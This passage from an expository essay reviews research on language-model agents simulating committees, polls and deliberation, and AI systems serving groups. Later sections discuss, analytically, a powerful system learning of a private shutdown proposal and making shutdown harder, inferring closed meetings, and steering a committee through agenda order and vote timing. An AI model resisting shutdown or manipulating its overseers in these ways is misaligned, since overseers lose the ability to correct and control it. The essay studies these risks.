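| Full consensus on a reworded puzzle (100 groups) | | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| Full consensus on a wrong answer to the reworded puzzle | | 43.3% | 74.0% |

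The first row uses a comparison adopted after the results were in, but a second method, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps. A different model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed too often.

The rows on hidden messages show that groups in the two modes agreed for different reasons. Most of the consensus in chat mode came from the exchange, while 91 percent of groups in reasoning mode agreed without any exchange because the agents solved the same familiar puzzle separately. Only 17.1 percent of the reasoning agents kept their initial answer throughout the discussion. A reader who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this agreement for persuasion.

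The reworded puzzle replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. The reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, but three groups in four now agreed on a wrong answer. A system that used agreement among its simulated members to measure confidence would have assigned high confidence to answers that were usually wrong.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) studied how groups reach an answer. They compared all 500 human chats with groups of three agents that could ask for the floor, change their answers and leave when they wished. The human groups and most kinds of model group were similar in that discussion improved the average member's score more often than it took the group above its best member's starting score. The first happened in 63.8 percent of the human groups and the second in 18.4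 percent.

In the discussions themselves, the agents followed the majority more than people did and settled on an answer earlier. Human chats averaged 28 turns, compared with 5 to 13 for the agents. People nearly always brought up a card that only one member had chosen at the start, while the agents often never mentioned it. On a real committee, the equivalent of that card could be the regulator's figures on deaths from cold. If the simulated regulator doesn't mention them, the simulated committee votes for equal hours.

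Tak and colleagues also fitted an equation based on the Friedkin–Johnsen model to both sets of chats, and it fitted the agents' chats better than the people's. Checking one kind of committee model against the other is therefore risky, because an averaging model and a group of language models could match each other and both be wrong about the humans.

More capable models may not fix this. Tak and colleagues chose fairly small models because groups of GPT-5 agents ended with 98.3 percent accuracy, which left almost no disagreement to study. A good simulation of a person who gets the puzzle wrong has to make the same mistake and abandon it for the same reasons. Training a model to be right more often does not obviously help with that.

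### Rebuilding a poll on nuclear power

Most committee decisions can't be scored against a correct answer. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds. In a second version, each agent made its three statements without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

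| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

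The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six models' simulations ended with a majority against it. In five of the six simulations, the starting opinions already differed significantly from the real panel's. Reading the summaries then moved five of the simulated panels away from construction, while the real panel moved slightly towards it.

The last two columns are the strongest evidence against the idea that these agents deliberate. The agents changed their minds about as much when they talked to themselves as when they heard others' arguments. The columns differ by at most 9 points, so hearing those arguments made little difference to the overall result.

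The panel's steady 59 percent counts only the people who had made up their minds. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent at the start to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. When Jang and colleagues also let their agents be undecided, between 11 and 67 percent were undecided at the start, depending on the model.

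All six models had learned how the real poll ended, but their simulations still did not match the real panel. This knowledge did not cause the mismatch. When Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away.

Another test helps explain why discussion mattered so little. Jang and colleagues showed each agent the same opposing argument with different labels or none. With GPT-6-sol, 74.5 percent of agents switched sides when the argument had no label, 18.1 percent when the label attributed it to another participant, and 92.6 percent when the label presented it as the agent's own previous statement.

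This seems to contradict Tak and colleagues, whose agents followed their peers too much. The tests differ in their models, the kind of question, and whether agents saw a majority's answers or one person's argument, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. The direction of the error in agreement varies too. In a small companion experiment to the card puzzle replay, based on the classroom discussion of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the twenty students did. A modeller therefore can't correct a simulated committee by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

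### Convincing transcripts

The simulated discussions often read well, even when no agent changes its mind. Jang and colleagues had two language models rate discussions of other Korean policy questions on how well speakers justified their views, respected others and responded to them. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high on all three measures as groups in which 47 percent of agents did. The ratings are rough, since human annotators often disagreed with the models and with each other.

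Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reaches a similar conclusion from 1,980 simulated discussions on twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as good as human ones by the usual measures of quality, but their views were only about a third as diverse at the start. To see whether discussion improved a group's reasoning, Flechtner used a measure that compares every pair of members:

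$$DRI = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i,C_j) - \rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

$C_i$ holds member $i$'s ratings of the arguments, $P_i$ is the member's ranking of the policies, $\rho$ is the correlation between two members, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is 1 if members agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the reasons for them. Two members can therefore oppose each other on everything and still score well, as long as they disagree about the policies as much as about the reasons. The index reliably rises in successful human assemblies. It rose only slightly among the agents, mainly on tractable questions and little on ethically contested ones.

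Flechtner also found that views moved apart during the simulated discussions, whereas human assemblies usually bring them together. This contrast is uncertain, because discussion did not reliably reduce disagreement in the human polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed. The lack of diversity at the start is a clearer problem. If all five simulated representatives begin with nearly the same view of cold homes, their meeting cannot show how the real five would settle a dispute.

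### From strangers to a standing committee

All of these tests differ in some way from the task of modelling a committee like the one that runs the power system. The people in the card puzzle and the nuclear poll met for a single exercise. Members of a standing committee know whose forecasts have been right and who gave way last time. Their shared history could make them easier to predict, because they have habits, or harder, because an argument about one month's power cuts may really be about the previous month's. The Federal Reserve tests do involve a standing committee, but they compare decisions and votes, and none checks the simulated discussion against the real transcript.

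The simulated members also had very little information. In the nuclear poll, each agent knew only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The real sessions lasted three days and included experts and moderators, while the agents had two short summaries and three rounds of brief statements. The set-up may therefore explain some of the failure. When Jang and colleagues told agents which side their real counterpart had first chosen, the final results came closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents stayed on the side they had been given.

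A system that had served a committee for years would have far richer records, but richer profiles don't guarantee accurate simulations. Seok and colleagues based their profiles on members' careers, past speeches and meeting transcripts, yet two of the five simulated regular voters matched the real person's vote half the time or less.

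## AI systems that serve groups, and the risks of modelling their discussions

Several AI systems already serve groups without simulating a whole meeting, and they differ in how much they have to predict. A developer that surveys the public only has to count the answers. An AI mediator proposes wording that the members then judge. An AI representative has to predict what an absent person would say. An assistant shared by a whole committee may not have to predict anything while its instructions are clear, but may have to predict a great deal when they don't cover a situation.

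### Asking the public how a model should behave

Collective alignment means shaping an AI system's behaviour using the judgments of many people, not only its developer's. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might want different things, and explained the rankings. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. Instead, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

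That figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have given higher ranks to answers people like wherever the Model Spec is vague. Agreement with the text itself could be lower.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. One used only a reasoning model. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, which took longer but caught points the automated process missed, including that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. The reviewers also weighed risks that individual ratings could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would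 make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The survey participants didn't discuss anything with each other, so OpenAI had no deliberation to predict, but it didn't learn what people would have concluded after hearing each other's reasons. OpenAI lists more context and more time for deliberation among the improvements it needs.

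Two years earlier, *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) had suggested using language models to imitate the missing discussion. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted to address a problem of scale. A panel of citizens can help write a developer's general rules, but a reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the developer may face millions of detailed questions about what a chatbot should answer.

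The developer would collect questions whose answers depend on values, pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them with AI assistants for looking up facts, and record the discussions. It would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. To answer a new question, the model would simulate a discussion among people with different backgrounds, and a voting rule or negotiated compromise would produce an answer. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that a user could press to contest it. This would start a simulated panel discussion, which the user could read or join.

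Leike's plan to simulate panels needs far more prediction than a survey does. According to Leike, the most relevant measure is whether a simulated panel reaches the same decision as a real one, but this is also the most expensive to check. Leike expected people who change their minds to be hard to simulate, and the later finding that simulated groups often agree too readily suggests they still are. Better-informed simulated participants might make better decisions, but people's values tend to change as they learn, so a well-informed copy may no longer represent the original person. The few people recorded at the start would also have much more influence than everyone else. If a decision turned out badly, there would be nobody to blame, because no person had made it.

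### Drafts that the members judge

An AI mediator drafts statements or compromises for a group whose members take part themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known example, the Habermas Machine, to make structured deliberation cheaper and to hear people's voices more equally. Like the mediator in the experiment that Jarrett and colleagues reused, it drafts a statement from people's written opinions, then revises it using their critiques. In a large study in the United Kingdom, people rated its statements above those of human mediators.

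A mediator still has to make predictions. In 2022 some of the same researchers trained a forerunner to write statements that the members of a small group would probably endorse. But a bad prediction does little harm when the members read the draft and can object to it. If a mediator proposes to the power committee that homes with electric heating get shorter cuts, the regulator can reply that gas boilers also stop working without electricity. The next draft can take this into account even if the mediator didn't foresee the objection.

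The procedure depends on people having time to read and write, so it would not have helped at two in the morning. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still return as the discussion develops.

Popular statements can also leave out dissenters, as when the mediator in that experiment passed over unusual critiques. Critch and Krueger warn that a service that pushes harder for agreement than for truth could lead a committee into groupthink. They also worry about a system that is good at finding plans everyone can accept, because if the power companies and the regulator can always agree on a plan without settling how many people the cold kills, nobody has much reason to find out.

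### Representatives for absent people

Habermolt, the website that Low and colleagues built, goes further by letting AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through open discussions and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, determines the winning statement. Users can read and change everything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

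When Low and colleagues wrote their report in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote unaided averaged 0.745, while opinions based on an interview with the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unaided opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people willing to be interviewed may hold more unusual views. Still, the repeated opening suggests that the agents often expressed the view the language model usually produces on a topic instead of the user's.

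Users could have corrected this, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction usually updates the memory and so affects later opinions, but similar mistakes in earlier deliberations remain until the user finds each one. The site also doesn't distinguish between users whose agent was wrong and users who changed their minds. Anyone using such records to study how people's views develop would need to know the difference.

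The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues had two language models judge how well statements represented the agents' users, compared with a simple summary of the users' opinions, and how easily a policymaker could act on the statements.

| | Preferred to the simple summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Ease of acting on it, from 1 to 5 (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement chosen by the agents' vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
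| Statement from one model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on which automated judge is used. Being specific reduces representation by 36 percentage points with one judge and by 6 with the other. A committee would still recognise the problem, because a statement like "spread the remaining cuts fairly" can win everyone's support but is too vague to carry out.

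Sending representatives creates another difficulty, because discussion is supposed to change participants' minds. If the five members of the power committee all sent agents, the regulator's agent might present the figures on deaths from cold, but the two members they would have persuaded would not be there to hear them. Those members' agents would have to predict the change or vote according to the members' original views.

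### One assistant for the whole committee

Assistants built for one person often end up involving several. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such cases. An assistant may reveal one user's stored data to another, draw sensitive conclusions about someone who never used it, or treat a bystander's remark as an instruction from its user. On a committee, the last mistake would mean treating one member's suggestion as an instruction from all five members.

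Muses-Bench measures how well assistants perform when several people are in charge. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on it, and nearly all of them carried out instructions less accurately when users conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.86 when the instructions were compatible to 0.62 when they conflicted. Stronger models lost less, and GLM-5.3 fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. GLM-5.3 was also the best at scheduling, but its score fell from 85.2 percent when participants disclosed their full availability to 75.0 percent when they disclosed only part of it. Committee members who withhold information to help them bargain would presumably cause similar trouble.

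In these tests, an assistant had to protect information such as a salary database while unauthorised users kept asking for it, sometimes falsely claiming permission. Privacy scores fell as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A model can avoid leaks by refusing more requests, but then it also refuses authorised users. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness to authorised users. Testing an assistant once therefore gives little evidence of whether it will keep secrets for a committee that uses it for years.

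Because Yang and colleagues supplied the rules in advance, a model could get a perfect score by following them, without being able to infer what the group wants. The scenarios also leave out the arguments committee members often have about the rules themselves. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as the natural rule. They recommend basing authority on an explicit policy that others can audit, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions.

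### Discussions that the system should ignore

An AI system needs information about a committee's deliberation to model it, but the committee should be able to keep some discussions from the system. In Direction 21 of their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger argue that a committee overseeing a powerful system needs to discuss the system's performance in private. They compare this to an employee's performance review, where colleagues speak more freely if the employee is absent. Suppose the regulator suspects that the power system is pursuing the wrong goals and should be shut down. The regulator may not propose a shutdown if the other members might reject it and the system might learn of the proposal and make a later shutdown harder.

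Locked rooms and secure computers are the obvious protection, but they can fail, and a capable system might work out what was said from what the members do afterwards. Critch and Krueger therefore propose an additional constraint: the system should ignore the private discussion even if it sees it. They treat the discussion as one of the causes of the message that the committee finally sends. The message may influence the system, but the discussion may influence it only through the message. One way to write this is

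$$P(a \mid m, d) = P(a \mid m, d')$$

where $m$ is the message, $d$ and $d'$ are any two discussions that could have led to it, and $a$ is the system's action. If the committee sends the message "carry on until March", the system must be just as likely to take any given action whether all five members were content or two of them wanted to shut it down.

Critch and Krueger note that the mathematics resembles work on preventing discrimination. A bank can require its lending model to give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Here, the private discussion takes the place of the protected characteristic. Researchers have also developed causal versions of this requirement, which block some routes of influence and leave others open. These seem closer to what a committee needs.

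If the constraint keeps the system from ever acting on leaked discussions, the members may come to believe there are no leaks. If someone or a fault later disabled the constraint, the system would gain a large store of private information all at once. Critch and Krueger therefore want the constraint to supplement ordinary security, not replace it.

The constraint also conflicts directly with Direction 22, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge. The discussion $d$ is the best evidence of what "fairly" meant to the people who voted for it, and the constraint forbids the system to use it. A committee could resolve much of this conflict by releasing transcripts of its meetings about power cuts and keeping its meetings about the system closed. But a model fitted to the open meetings would learn that the regulator is cautious and that two members usually follow the regulator's lead, and it could use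 this to forecast the closed meeting on a shutdown without any leak. To protect such a meeting, the constraint would have to cover the system's forecasts as well as its observations, which is harder to check because there would be no stolen transcript as evidence. Critch and Krueger suggest that better tools for inspecting AI systems might reveal when a system is deducing private information, so that its operators could return it to an earlier state.

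Members may also want to keep things from each other. Critch and Krueger suggest that members could tell only the system about a preference or a doubt, which might help it find a plan everyone can accept. They add that this requires a high level of trust. The leaks that Yang and colleagues measured are a good reason not to trust systems that much for now.

### Predicting a committee and steering it

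A system that can predict how a committee will react to each agenda can choose the one that leads to the decision it favours. The order of the votes decided the winner in the voting cycle described earlier, and the timing of the vote decided the outcome in the example where opinions changed round by round. A system that prepares the papers and suggests when to vote could exploit either effect without saying anything false.

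An AI system can influence a committee's decisions without intending to. If developers reward the system whenever the committee approves its plans, training could favour whatever wording and timing win approval, and a good model of the committee would make these easier to find. Even an honest forecast can change a decision. If the system announces that the committee will probably vote four to one, the dissenting member may not bother to argue.

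Every useful adviser influences decisions, so banning influence would make the system useless. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to separate acceptable influence from other kinds by using deliberative polls as the standard. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that these polls are a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with a language model move opinions in the same direction as such a poll, Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable.

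In the study, 4,088 people in the United States were assigned to chat with one of six models. About three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel as a control group. The study used 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Around 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average shifts in the policy group's views were positively associated with the shifts in the original polls, for questions on both US politics ($p = 0.02$) and AI chatbots ($p = 0.01$). The control group showed no such association.

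The original polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the conversations left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would, though they did not test this. They also caution that a model can move opinions in the same direction as a poll by quite different means, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

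The benchmark is useful for spotting a model that pushes public opinion in an odd direction, especially one that benefits the model's maker. It would be much less useful for protecting the power committee, because the participants talked to a model one at a time and no deliberative poll exists on which districts should lose electricity in January. It also measures only changes of opinion, so it would miss a system that changed the result by reordering the agenda without changing any member's opinion. Letting a person set the agenda and the time of the vote would probably be better protection against that.

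### Whether people still decide

Some critics object to using language models in formal democratic decisions even if the predictions are accurate and nobody is manipulated. In their view, parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and a machine that produced the same results would not preserve that value. Where people have unequal power and disagree deeply about morals and politics, they also need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. A simulated vote is a poor substitute, because the losing side has no particular reason to accept it. These critics would still allow language models to help in the informal public sphere, where citizens find information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

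The objection applies most clearly to parliaments and elections. A committee of companies that share a power grid has a weaker claim to democratic value, but its decisions affect people who have no seat on it, and the regulator is there partly on their behalf. If the system predicted the regulator's vote and acted on the prediction, the public would have nobody to question about the decision.

Leike answers that people should always take part in important decisions, and that simulation should supply cheap approximations for the many small ones that no panel will ever consider. On this view, if a simulated panel didn't decide how a chatbot should answer, the developer's staff usually would. A simulation can also inform a decision without making it. The power committee's system could show the members a simulated argument against their plan before they vote, and a mistake in the simulation would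 then waste a few minutes of their time.

This seems right for advice that people read before they decide. It is less convincing when the system acts first and people may correct it afterwards, because someone has to decide which decisions are small, and people may not use their right to correct the rest. More than 90 percent of Habermolt's users never did. A right to review the power cuts the morning after the shortage would also come too late for the districts that had already lost power.
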